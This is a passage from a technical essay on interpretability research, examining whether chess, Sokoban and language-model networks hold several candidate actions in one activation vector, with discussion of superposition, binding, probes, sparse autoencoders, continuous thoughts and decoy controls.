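The carrot couplet is the only one of these experiments that found two possible endings at the same planning site without researchers inserting either. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active on the newline, and a line can end in only one of them. They meet most of the conditions for candidate actions. The model could write either word, researchers could suppress "rabbit" while leaving "habit" available, and "habit" was active in the original couplet even though the model never wrote it. The switch to "habit" is consistent with both words being candidates, but it does not show whether the model used the "habit" features already active on the newline or worked out a new ending.

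The example doesn't show that the model compares the two words. In the Sokoban network, two pushes on the same square inhibit each other, and removing the connections between them leaves both active. Lindsey and colleagues describe no such inhibition between "rabbit" and "habit". Both words may be active only because both fit the sound, in which case the model might not choose between them until the final step turns scores into probabilities. The example is also a single poem, which the researchers selected because their method worked on it.

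Studies that steer towards one answer at a time provide little evidence about whether a model also represents other answers. Maar and colleagues asked neutral questions with two plausible answers, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" ("an elephant" or "a whale"). Steering shifted both the noun and the article in the expected direction. But the steering vector came from other questions, each of which pointed to one of the two animals, so its success doesn't show that the model had represented both before steering. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen tested only for the expected word, although "bookkeeper" could also answer their question about financial records and would require "a" instead of "an".

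Language models can certainly represent words that they do not write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reads activations with a tool that the researchers call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the vector h at one position would change the final layer's vector at that position and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

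J = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later position) / ∂h(this layer, this position).

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because J is an average, a high score reflects what the activation would tend to make the model say across many contexts, rather than what the model is about to say in this one.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" scored highest across a range of layers, although it appeared in neither the instruction nor the copied sentence. Without an instruction of this kind, the target words almost never scored highest. In another experiment, the researchers added the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model did not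 write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it reported what it had detected.

This makes it more plausible that "habit" could be active on a newline without the model writing it. But "orange" was not a candidate action here, because the model was copying a fixed sentence and "orange" was not an alternative to "crookedly".

Another experiment in the same study comes closer to a choice. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. They used the lens to read the activations just before the name, where "Soccer" scored highly, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the lens generally ranked ten possible answers in much the same order as the model's output did.

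The ranking might mean that the model was weighing ten sports, or, more simply, it could be an early version of the output probabilities, since the model was about to answer. Like the lens that read Leela's intermediate layers, this one scores every option, whether or not the network treats it as an option. The exchange doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers deliberately inserted answers from outside the model's ten most likely.

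Words that score highly together may not be alternative actions. The researchers asked the model to silently count the characters in each line of a text. After a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These numbers exclude one another, as two rhymes for the same line do, but they are better understood as uncertainty about one fact than as six candidate actions, because the model was estimating a length rather than deciding what to do.

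## Several candidates in one activation vector

In the carrot couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active on one newline, so a single vector held two possible endings. Chess and Sokoban networks can keep many actions apart by storing them on different squares, but candidates at the same position have to share the same numbers. On the usual account, the vector at that position is a weighted sum,

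h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1, and aᵢ is the feature's strength. To read the first strength, a later layer or a researcher can take the inner product of h with v₁:

h · v₁ = a₁ + a₂(v₂ · v₁) + … + aₙ(vₙ · v₁).

If all the directions are at right angles, every term after a₁ is zero and the reading is exact. But a vector of 1,024 numbers can hold only 1,024 such directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. Each active feature then adds a small error, called interference, to the readings of the others.

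### How many candidates fit

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d in size, positive or negative. In 1,024 dimensions this is 1/32, or about 0.031. If ten candidates are active, each at strength 1, nine of them shift the reading of the tenth by about √9 × 0.031 ≈ 0.09, because errors with random signs partly cancel. A reading of 0.9 or 1.1 is still easy to tell from 0.

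The harder task is to avoid detecting moves that are absent. Suppose a readout checks 4,096 possible moves, one for each pair of squares, and counts a move as present if its reading is above 0.5. With ten active moves, readings for absent moves typically have an error of about 0.10, so a false detection would need an error five times larger than usual and would almost never happen. With forty active moves, the typical error is 0.20, and about 0.6% of the absent moves would pass the threshold, adding 23 false detections to the forty real moves. The vector can therefore have directions for thousands of possible moves, but this readout works well only when a few dozen at most are active together.

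Weak candidates get lost in the noise much sooner. The signal from a move at strength 0.1 is about as large as the noise from nine others at strength 1, so a simple readout could miss an alternative that the network had nearly rejected.

The calculation gives only a rough scale for real networks. Candidates share the vector with state features, and a hundred of those at strength 1 would add noise of about 0.3 to a candidate's reading, even if no other candidate were active. Learned directions also aren't random, and the directions for two similar moves may overlap by far more than 0.03. But a later layer can remove much of the noise by setting small readings to zero.

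For words, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that relatively few of the Jacobian lens's directions are strongly active at a time. An activation can be split into these directions in many ways, so the researchers limit how many words a sum may contain, and they call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary. The number of words found in a vector therefore depends partly on this limit, even when every word has a known direction.

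### Which piece goes where

Interference gets smaller in wider vectors, but the binding problem does not. Suppose a chess network is considering a knight move to f5 and a rook move to d1, and stores each move as a direction for the piece plus a direction for the target square. Then

(knight + f5) + (rook + d1) = (knight + d1) + (rook + f5).

Both pairs of moves produce exactly the same vector, so no probe can tell them apart.

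In 1990, Smolensky proposed tensor products as a solution. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains the method as multiplying a vector for a "filler" by a vector for its "role", which gives a matrix, and then adding up the matrices. Here the pieces can be the fillers and the target squares the roles. Let knight = (1, 0), rook = (0, 1), f5 = (1, 0) and d1 = (0, 1). If rows stand for pieces, columns for squares, and a semicolon starts a new row, the two pairs of moves become

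knight ⊗ f5 + rook ⊗ d1 = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

knight ⊗ d1 + rook ⊗ f5 = [0 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 0] = [0 1; 1 0].

The sums now differ. Multiplying each matrix by the vector for f5 gives the piece that moves there. The first matrix gives (1, 0), the knight, and the second gives (0, 1), the rook. The squares' vectors need not be at right angles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which adopts the hypothesis that neural networks store information in this form, notes that exact readout is possible if the role vectors (here, the squares' vectors) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

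Tensor products need a lot of space. Encoding the piece type and target square takes 6 × 64 = 384 numbers, but encoding the source and target squares takes 64 × 64 = 4,096, over five times as many as Leela stores per square. A network could compress the matrix into fewer numbers, but its entries would overlap and interfere. It could also learn one direction for each whole move, with no separate parts for the piece and the square. This would avoid the ambiguity too, but anything the network learned about knight moves to f5 would not automatically carry over to knight moves elsewhere.

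A network that compares candidates has to bind values to them as well. Suppose that one vector contains both moves, correctly bound, plus the features "wins a queen" and "loses a rook". If these are simply added, the vector is the same whichever move wins the queen. The network has two moves and two evaluations but can't use them to choose. It could solve this by scaling each move's matrix by its value:

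0.9 (knight ⊗ f5) + 0.2 (rook ⊗ d1) = [0.9 0; 0 0.2].

A later layer can then subtract one entry from the other and favour the knight. So a researcher who decodes two moves and two values from a vector still has to show which value belongs to which move before claiming that the network compares the moves.

### Binding in language models

Language models can keep track of which things belong together in a text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that they do this with tags called binding IDs. If a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the model adds one tag to its vectors for Alice and Paris and another to those for Bob and Rome. It answers a question about Alice by finding the city with the matching tag. To test for such tags, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026)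 subtracts the average vector for Alice's tag at the position of the question and adds the average vector for Bob's. If the model matches tags, it should then answer the question about Alice with Bob's city.

Blends of working tags often work as tags too, but random vectors do not. Models are also less reliable at distinguishing tags that are close together, which may limit how many pairs they can track. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models and ten tasks, found that matching by position becomes unreliable for items in the middle of a list. For those items, models also use the paired word or a pointer to the item itself.

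Most of this evidence doesn't bear on candidates that share one vector. Tags can simply be added to Alice and Paris because the two words are at different token positions, each with its own vector. Within one vector, adding tags t₁ and t₂ would give

(knight + t₁) + (f5 + t₁) + (rook + t₂) + (d1 + t₂),

which is again the same sum if the squares trade places.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because it looks for binding in a single vector. The researchers gave three open models, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, sentences such as "the doctor treated the nurse" and the same sentences with the roles reversed. They varied the grammar so that word order did not reveal the roles. A linear probe on the last token's vector identified who did what with 98–99% accuracy. One vector therefore distinguishes two sentences with the same parts, at least for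 word pairs that the probe had trained on.

The result did not extend to new pairs. When the researchers trained the probe on some pairs and tested it on another, such as driver and passenger, its accuracy at the last token fell to 28%, well below chance. They attribute this to the probing setup. It could also mean that the models represent facts about particular pairs, such as "the doctor is the one treating", without a general code for roles. Either kind of representation would distinguish two candidates, but a general code would also let a network apply the same evaluation to any candidate.

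Dawlah and colleagues also split each vector into the part that the Jacobian lens expresses as a short list of words and the remainder. Probes on the lens's part were only 57–59% accurate, slightly worse than probes on a random part of the same size, while probes on the remainder did almost as well as probes on the whole vector. A lens that lists "knight", "rook", "f5" and "d1" would therefore not show which moves the network represents. However, the lens's part can matter for binding. When they removed its ten strongest directions at the word for one of the people, the largest model trained to follow instructions fell from 99% to 74% accuracy on questions about roles. Neither of the other models showed clear damage specific to roles.

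### Present, probable or good

A strength of 0.8 for the knight move could mean that the move is present in the activations, that the network is likely to play it, or that the move is good. In the forgotten chess puzzle, Leela gave the capture on f1 a 5.8% chance of being played but a 99.8% chance of winning, so a network's probability of playing a move can differ greatly from the value it assigns to that move.

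Changing the position can help tell these readings apart. Suppose a researcher makes the rival rook move worse without affecting the knight move. If the knight move's strength in the activations represents its probability, it should rise, because the knight move now has less competition. If it represents presence, or value on a fixed scale, it should stay the same. To separate those two, the researcher can change the position so that the knight move is still the best move but wins a pawn instead of a queen. The strength should then fall if it represents value, but not if it represents presence. The first test can fail if the network stores values relative to the other options, since relative values also rise when a rival gets worse.

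A single number is also a poor way to store both whether the network has evaluated a move and how good the move is. If a move has strength 0, the network may have evaluated it as worthless or never evaluated it. To record that a move has been evaluated and found bad, the network needs either negative strengths or a separate value bound to the move.

### Two candidates or one uncertain forecast

Even when the strengths are probabilities, a blend of two moves may be a forecast rather than a pair of options the network is choosing between. Suppose Leela is playing White and represents Black's reply as half a pawn capture and half a king move. Leela can't choose Black's move, so the blend is a forecast. The distinction is less obvious for Leela's own moves, because a forecast of its next move could have exactly the same strengths as two candidates it is still choosing between.

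The way later layers use the blend can show whether it represents a forecast or a set of candidates. Averaging often makes sense for a forecast. If Black has two equally likely replies, one leaving White ahead by four points and the other by two, White can expect to be ahead by three. With candidates, the network has to work out the consequences of each option separately and keep track of which result belongs to which option. Averaging the options themselves can turn two good actions into a bad one, as when a driver who could pass a tree on the left or the right steers down the middle.

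Averaging causes a similar problem with words. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, points out that if a network averages the scores of two possible continuations, the final step multiplies their probabilities instead of averaging them. For an equal blend of A and B, the probability of a word y is proportional to

√(p(y after A) × p(y after B)).

Suppose A leads to "left" with probability 0.9, "right" with 0.001 and "straight" with 0.099, and B is the same with "left" and "right" swapped. Averaging the probabilities gives "left" and "right" about 0.45 each. Averaging the scores instead gives them about 0.19 each and "straight" 0.62, although neither A nor B favoured "straight".

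The output step also limits which forecasts a single vector can express. A language model usually scores each word by the inner product of its final vector h with a fixed vector for that word. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if h has too few dimensions for the variety of distributions in a language, the model must get some of them wrong. Chang and McCallum (2022) found that a few related words can cause trouble by themselves. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) explains their result with the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose vectors form a parallelogram:

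king + woman = queen + man.

Taking the inner product of both sides with h shows that the scores of "king" and "woman" must have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". Since the final step turns sums of scores into products of probabilities,

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man).

If the next word in a story should be "king" or "woman" with equal probability, and never "queen" or "man", the model can't output these probabilities. If "king" and "woman" each have probability p, then "queen" and "man" must together have at least 2p, so p can't exceed 25%. Word vectors in real models form only approximate parallelograms, so the limit is less strict in practice. The cause is the same as in the chess example. If "king" is the sum of "ruler" and "male", and "woman" is the sum of "commoner" and "female", the same parts also add up to "queen" and "man".

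The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both finish with the model's usual output step. If either lens gives "king" and "woman" high scores, it must also give a high score to "queen" or "man", even if neither was a candidate. This limit comes from the readout. The vector could still hold "king" and "woman" as two bound candidates that a nonlinear layer can separate.

### Continuous thoughts

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, and each written word commits the model to one continuation. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead feeds the model's final vector back as the input at the next position. This vector, called a continuous thought, could in principle carry several possible next steps. Researchers in this area call that superposition, even if the directions representing those steps do not overlap.

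Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a small transformer can use such thoughts to search a graph, a set of points (nodes) with one-way links between them. The task is to decide which of two destinations can be reached from a starting node. They constructed a two-layer transformer in which thought number c is

t(c) = (1/√N) × (sum of the vectors for all nodes reachable within c steps),

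where N is the number of those nodes. The first layer collects the start and end of each link at one position. In the second layer, the thought attends to the links whose starting node it already contains, and adds the nodes at the other end. An MLP then removes weak noise and makes the remaining strengths equal. After enough steps, the model picks the destination with the larger inner product with the thought. The number of steps need only match the longest distance between nodes in the graph. The best known result for a transformer of fixed depth that writes out its steps requires a number that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

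Suppose the start s links to a and b, a links to c, and b links to d. The second thought is

t(2) = (s + a + b + c + d)/√5.

If a linked to d and b linked to c instead, t(2) would be identical. Zhu and colleagues describe the thoughts as holding several search traces, but the formula contains only nodes and does not record that c was reached through a. The nodes are enough to tell whether c is reachable, but to choose a or b as the first step towards c, the model would have to recover the route from the links in its input or from earlier thoughts. The set of reachable nodes is more like OthelloGPT's set of legal moves than a list of plans under evaluation.

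The proof also avoids interference by using a vector at least as long as the vocabulary, which lets every node have its own direction at right angles to the others. But Zhu and colleagues found something similar in a two-layer model they trained from scratch. It solved nearly all the problems, whereas a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps solved 83%. Its thoughts had larger inner products with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones, and larger still with nodes on the way to the answer. The strengths therefore reflect more than whether a node is present. They might represent how likely each node is to be the next correct step, since training rewarded predicting that step. However, a second model, trained to predict random nodes at the right distance, developed a similar pattern. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, argues that a simplified model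 keeps several nodes active because its preference for particular links stays bounded during training.

### Whether trained models use them

Later studies found that models already trained on ordinary language often don't use their continuous thoughts. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with the Coconut method on graph problems written in English. The model solved 99.0% of them both with and without its continuous thoughts. The final answer already dominated the first thought, so the model seems to have computed the answer while processing the question.

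The problems may have made this easier. According to *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), correct answers in graphs of this kind tend to have fewer incoming links than wrong ones, so a model can do better than chance without searching. The study also found that this shortcut affected its models with continuous thoughts much less than models that answered directly.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a very different result from a two-layer model trained from scratch. Without the thoughts, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. The thoughts favoured the correct next node but gave substantial probability to neighbours that led nowhere. These results are the best evidence that a trained network both holds several alternatives in one vector and depends on that vector. But 13.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Removing the thoughts probably disrupts how the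 model answers as well as its search, so the drop doesn't measure how much the alternatives themselves contribute.

Width mattered more than depth. With about 15 million parameters, a two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers reached 96.0%, while a twelve-layer model with vectors of 320 numbers reached 72.4%. No model with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer got above 68.3%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' construction, which stores three copies of the vocabulary in each vector. The vocabulary here had 40 tokens, so the construction would need at least 120 numbers per vector, which doesn't explain why 320 were too few.

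Several alternatives can also be readable from a vector without contributing to the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut, whose thoughts feed back into the model, with a model that had learned placeholder tokens instead. On graph problems, both appeared to search in the same way, spreading probability over several nodes and then concentrating it on those that lead to the answer. Yet removing the thoughts changed Coconut's accuracy on these problems only from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, removing them cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, but there the thoughts rarely contained more than one intermediate result.

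Another approach, Soft Thinking, needs no extra training and feeds a model a weighted average of word vectors instead of one chosen word. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models rely mostly on the word with the largest weight. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced the blend with that word alone and found almost no change in the later activations. Their test was weak because the blends were about as uneven as a 96% to 4% split, so the replacement removed little of any second word.

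Backour used more balanced blends. One test asked for the colour of something represented by a blend of three words, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". A model that preserved this blend would answer "red" with probability 50%. On average, the models gave the colour of the largest part a probability of 99.5%. Untrained copies of the same networks preserved two-word blends better than the trained ones, and the gap generally widened with model size. On a scale from 0 (the larger part takes over completely) to 1 (the blend is perfectly preserved), Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13 and its untrained copies scored 0.61.

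A blend can also disappear over several steps, even if the layers preserve it perfectly. Let w be the weight of option A and u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an equal blend and 1 for pure A. In the simplest case, Backour shows that each step changes u to

new u = tanh(Lu/2),

where L measures how differently the two options rank their possible continuations. With L = 4, a weight of 60% becomes 69%, 82%, 93% and then 97%. With L = 1, it becomes 55%, 52% and 51%, so the model soon loses track of which option was ahead. The dividing line is L = 2, and two pretrained models were mostly above it. Backour also proves that a correction which keeps K options in balance may need at least K − 1 numbers that depend on the context.

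The researchers made these blends themselves and inserted them at the model's input. The results suggest that averaging two words' input vectors is not enough to make a pretrained model explore both. A model might still hold two alternatives of its own in the middle layers, where it can give them separate directions, as Claude seems to have done with "rabbit" and "habit".

### Counting with sparse autoencoders

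So far, the directions have mostly been known in advance, as with word vectors or nodes in a graph. When they are unknown, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of features. It works much like the transcoder used on the carrot couplet, but reconstructs the activation itself instead of an MLP's output. It provides both the directions vᵢ and the strengths aᵢ, but the number of active features that stand for moves may not match the number of candidates.

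The count depends on the autoencoder's settings. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how one feature in a small autoencoder can split into two or more in a larger one. In the autoencoders it examined, identifying words that begin with L took two features, while N took only one. In the same way, "knight to f5" could split into "knight to f5 with check" and "knight to f5 without check". A researcher who searched with only the first feature would miss the move in positions where it doesn't give check. If the move instead split into one feature for the knight and another for f5, both would be active at once and one candidate would look like two.

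Features can also merge. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few features tends to combine those that often occur together, because rebuilding two of them imperfectly gives a smaller error than rebuilding one perfectly. Candidates are especially likely to be merged this way. If a network nearly always considers the same two moves together, and represents them with equal strength along directions v₁ and v₂, a single feature along v₁ + v₂ rebuilds both, so a count of features would find one candidate instead of two.

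The number of features an autoencoder may use at once matters too, so making it larger isn't enough to fix this. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on artificial data in which an average of 11 features were active at a time. An autoencoder that used 11 recovered the true features, while those that used 5 or 18 mixed them together. For chess or language, nobody knows the right number in advance, and the number of active candidates is part of what researchers want to find out. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that small autoencoders miss features that larger ones find, and that features in large ones can often be divided further.

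The errors can even look like competition between candidates. When two features rarely occur together, an autoencoder that uses too few features at a time can mix a negative amount of one into the other. A feature for the knight move might then include some of the rook move's direction with a minus sign. The network would seem to suppress the rook move whenever it considered the knight move, even though the minus sign came from the autoencoder. This doubt doesn't apply to the inhibition between Sokoban routes, because Taufeeque and colleagues found it in the agent's own weights.

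## Reading out an alternative that was not chosen

A probe can appear to detect a candidate that the network never represented. If a probe finds a rook move in a chess network's activations, the network may have represented the move, or the probe may have computed it from the piece positions encoded there. The network's output provides a separate check for the move it plays, but not for a move it rejects.

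It takes very little for a probe to work out a move. A rook on d4 can move to h4 if e4, f4 and g4 are empty (leaving aside what stands on h4). Let r be 1 if the rook is on d4 and 0 if not, and let e, f and g be 1 if a piece stands on the corresponding square. A linear probe can compute

r − e − f − g,

which equals 1 when the move is possible and 0 or less when it isn't. The probe would be right on every board, even if the activations contained only a description of the position.

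### What controls can rule out

Control tasks, the random-label checks on probes, come from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They then defined

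selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. Linear probes were more selective than probes with extra layers and had similar accuracy.

But selectivity can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored about 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control. Its selectivity of 19.8 points would make it the least selective method compared, although other experiments in the study suggested the opposite. This is probably because activations record which word is present, which makes any fixed assignment of tags to words easy to learn from them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the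 same tag in a control task, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation.

A control task wouldn't reveal that the rook probe computes the move itself. If we label each board yes or no at random, no rule predicts the labels of new boards, so accuracy on the control stays near 50% and the rook probe would have a selectivity of about 50 points. The control only tests for memorisation, and the rook probe gets the right answer by computing it from facts about the position.

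The right control also depends on the kind of readout. A direction computed by subtracting two averages has little capacity to memorise, so *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests such directions against random directions as well as random labels.

An input-only baseline, like the raw grid in the Sokoban study, is more useful for candidates. The rook probe would do just as well on the raw board, which would show that the activations add nothing. A network can also compute state features that are hard to see on the board, so a stricter baseline uses the activations of a second network that has processed the same input. A good general description of the input should appear in both networks.

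Another approach is to keep the network and the probe fixed and replace the real alternative with a decoy. A decoy, such as a legal but pointless rook move, is an option of the same form that the network has no reason to consider. If the probe detects the decoy as readily as the real alternative, it is probably detecting legality. This test works only if the decoy and the alternative don't also differ in some simple fact about the position.

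### Two correct paths and a decoy

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used decoys to test whether a transformer represents a correct answer that it doesn't give. They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists a graph's links as pairs of node labels, in random order. Node 1 is always the start and node 2 the goal, and the other labels change from graph to graph. Every graph has two correct paths that share no intermediate nodes, and the network may answer with either. Short paths have two intermediate nodes, as in "1 9 5 2", and long paths have four.

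This design solves the labelling problem that makes rejected chess moves hard to study. When the network writes one correct path, the researchers know which alternative it left out.

The main text describes one decoy per graph, but the appendix lists two for the short task and one for the long task. A decoy begins at the start, has the same length as a correct path and shares no intermediate nodes with the other paths, but ends at a node other than the goal. The researchers also attached random side branches to the paths to make their shape less obvious.

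They compressed the activations instead of training a probe to find the paths. On short paths, the activations for a whole prompt contain 591,360 numbers on average. An encoder network turns these into a short vector, which is replaced with the nearest of 256 stored vectors, and a decoder network is trained to rebuild the activations from that stored vector. After training, its index, from 0 to 255, serves as the prompt's code. The typical reconstruction error on short paths was 75% of the size of the original activations. A second compressor assigns each short path one of 512 codes.

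The researchers then measured the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = sum over all x and y of p(x, y) × log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ).

Suppose Y is one of two equally common nodes. The mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit if X determines Y, about 0.19 bits if the best guess from X is right 75% of the time whichever node is guessed, and 0 if X doesn't help predict Y.

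Finally, they divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy, using only problems the network solved. They did this for networks trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, and for networks trained to predict two upcoming tokens.

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
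| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so before the network has written any of its answer, its activations contain more information about the unused path than about the decoy. The compressor was never given the correct paths, so training did not reward it for solving the graph itself, which is an advantage over a probe. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the networks are aware of alternative branches.

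### A second path or a few connected nodes

The ratio could also be high because the network encodes which nodes connect to the goal, node 2. Only the two correct paths reach the goal, and the researchers never attached side branches to it. A network that only looks up the links containing a 2 will find the last intermediate node of each correct path and no decoy nodes. On short paths, that node is half of what distinguishes one path from another. The researchers found more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, and suggest that the network may work backwards from the goal. If so, it would reach a node of the unused path even if it never traced that path further.

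On long paths, there are too many possible paths to give each a useful code. The researchers instead measured the information about each intermediate node separately and took the average. Suppose that the activations carry 0.10 bits about every node of the decoy and about the first three nodes of the unused path, but 0.28 bits about the node next to the goal. The average for the unused path is

(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.28) / 4 = 0.145 bits,

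which gives a ratio of 1.45. These values are invented, but they show that extra information about a single node could produce the reported result. The change of measure also means that the fall from 7.60 to 1.45 can't show how much information the network loses as paths get longer.

The decoys also take many more forms than the correct paths. A correct short path always ends in 2, so it has 26 × 25 = 650 possible forms, while a decoy ends in a random label and has 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600. If the path codes include the last node, 512 codes describe the decoys much less precisely than the correct paths, which would lower the measured information about the decoys whatever the network did.

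Training can also lead the network to represent both paths without comparing them. If the training answers use each correct path equally often, the best prediction for the first intermediate node assigns 50% probability to each path, much as OthelloGPT's best prediction spreads probability across the legal moves.

The result is good evidence that the activations distinguish nodes on the unused path from nodes on a dead end, but much weaker evidence that the network represents the second path as a path. A harder test would use broken paths as decoys, where node a links to the start and node b links to the goal, but a and b are not linked. A broken path matches a correct one at both ends, so a network that encoded only the neighbours of the start and the goal would encode both equally well. If the ratio stayed well above 1 with these decoys, the network would have to represent something about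 how the nodes are connected. Computing the same ratio for an untrained network would show how much of it comes from the prompt alone.

### Forecasts of answers not given

In ordinary text, nobody can list the alternatives in advance, but researchers can find some of them by sampling many answers from a model. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) take one response, replace a token with another likely token, and let the model continue from there. Repeating this at every position shows how the probability of each final answer changes along the response. With GPT-3.5, a single token sometimes made one answer nearly certain.

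In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether these probabilities are present in the activations of Llama-3.2 3B, a small open model. In one problem, a trader sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to work out the percentage profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model answered "3% loss". It could still have reached the correct answer until it wrote the word "loss" partway through its working.

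The researchers steered the model towards the correct answer at each token. Steering worked fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across positions, its success correlated at 0.57 with the answer's original probability. The researchers suggest that steering works best while the model can still take other paths.

We would expect a similar correlation between uncertainty and steering success even if the activations contained nothing about the alternative answer, because success was measured as the increase in the answer's probability. Suppose steering always adds 1 to the log odds. An answer at 50% then rises to 73%, a gain of 23 points, while an answer at 1% rises to 2.7%, a gain of less than 2 points. The steering vector also came from late in the responses, where the final answer had probably already appeared in the text.

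The second experiment has a better control. Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the probabilities of all the final answers from Llama's activations. To estimate how much could be inferred from the words alone, they also trained probes on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it processed the same text. The error (the divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities) was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 1.53 when assigning equal probability to every answer.

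So Gemma's activations already provided about 94% of the improvement over the equal guess:

(1.53 − 0.19) / (1.53 − 0.11) ≈ 0.94.

Most of what the probe predicts can therefore be predicted from the text. The remaining gap might exist because Llama's activations contain information about its possible answers that the text doesn't, or because Gemma is smaller and interprets this text less well. The experiment used ten problems. Comparisons with several other models, including larger ones, would make the gap easier to interpret.

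In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) did a larger study of four models that write out their reasoning before answering. After each sentence of reasoning, they sampled ten continuations and counted how many ended in a particular behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. Linear probes on the activations predicted with 64–91% accuracy whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour has already happened, did much worse, especially early in the reasoning. This suggests that a direction for "the model has refused" differs from one for "the model is going to refuse", which is another reason to doubt steering vectors taken from the end of a response.

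These probes are mainly compared with random guesses and the dataset average, neither of which uses the text. A probe on a different model's activations would be a more informative comparison. In one example, 7 of 10 continuations complied when the reasoning started with "Okay", and 4 of 10 complied when it started with "Alright". With so few samples, this difference could easily be chance, even though it looks like something that only the model's own activations could reveal.

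These behaviours are also yes-or-no choices, so a 60% chance of complying means a 40% chance of refusing. A probe that reads one number can't show whether the model represents both options. Measures of general uncertainty have a similar limit. *U-Space* (2026) reads kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity, from activations, but detecting ambiguity doesn't reveal which answers the model is choosing between.

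An answer that the model sometimes gives also doesn't have to be present in the activations. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a standard network doesn't branch at random while it computes its output probabilities. Suppose that 30% of continuations from some point end in "3% profit". The model may already represent that answer at that point, or it may reach it only after sampling a few unusual words. The 30% is a share of many possible continuations, and the model has so far processed only the text that comes before them.

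### The averaging error

Averaging over runs can also make it look as if a system represents two options at once when it only ever represents one at a time. Suppose a reading of 1 means an option is fully present and 0 means it is absent. One system represents only A on five runs and only B on five others. Another represents both at half strength on all ten runs. Both systems average 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. To tell them apart, a researcher can multiply the two readings within each run and then average the products. This gives 0 for the first system and 0.25 for the second.

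Mutual information has the same weakness because it is calculated from counts over a whole dataset. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes networks only on average, not for individual prompts. Their ratio could be above 1 even if the activations encoded just one correct path in each graph, sometimes the one the network went on to write and sometimes the other.

In chess puzzles with two lines of play, Cruz found that changing the square for either line's third move often affected Leela's choice between the two first moves. But an average over the puzzles would show both effects even if Leela looked ahead along only one line in some puzzles and only the other in others. Counting the puzzles in which both effects appear would help show whether Leela looks ahead along both lines in the same puzzle.

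### One reach plan or two

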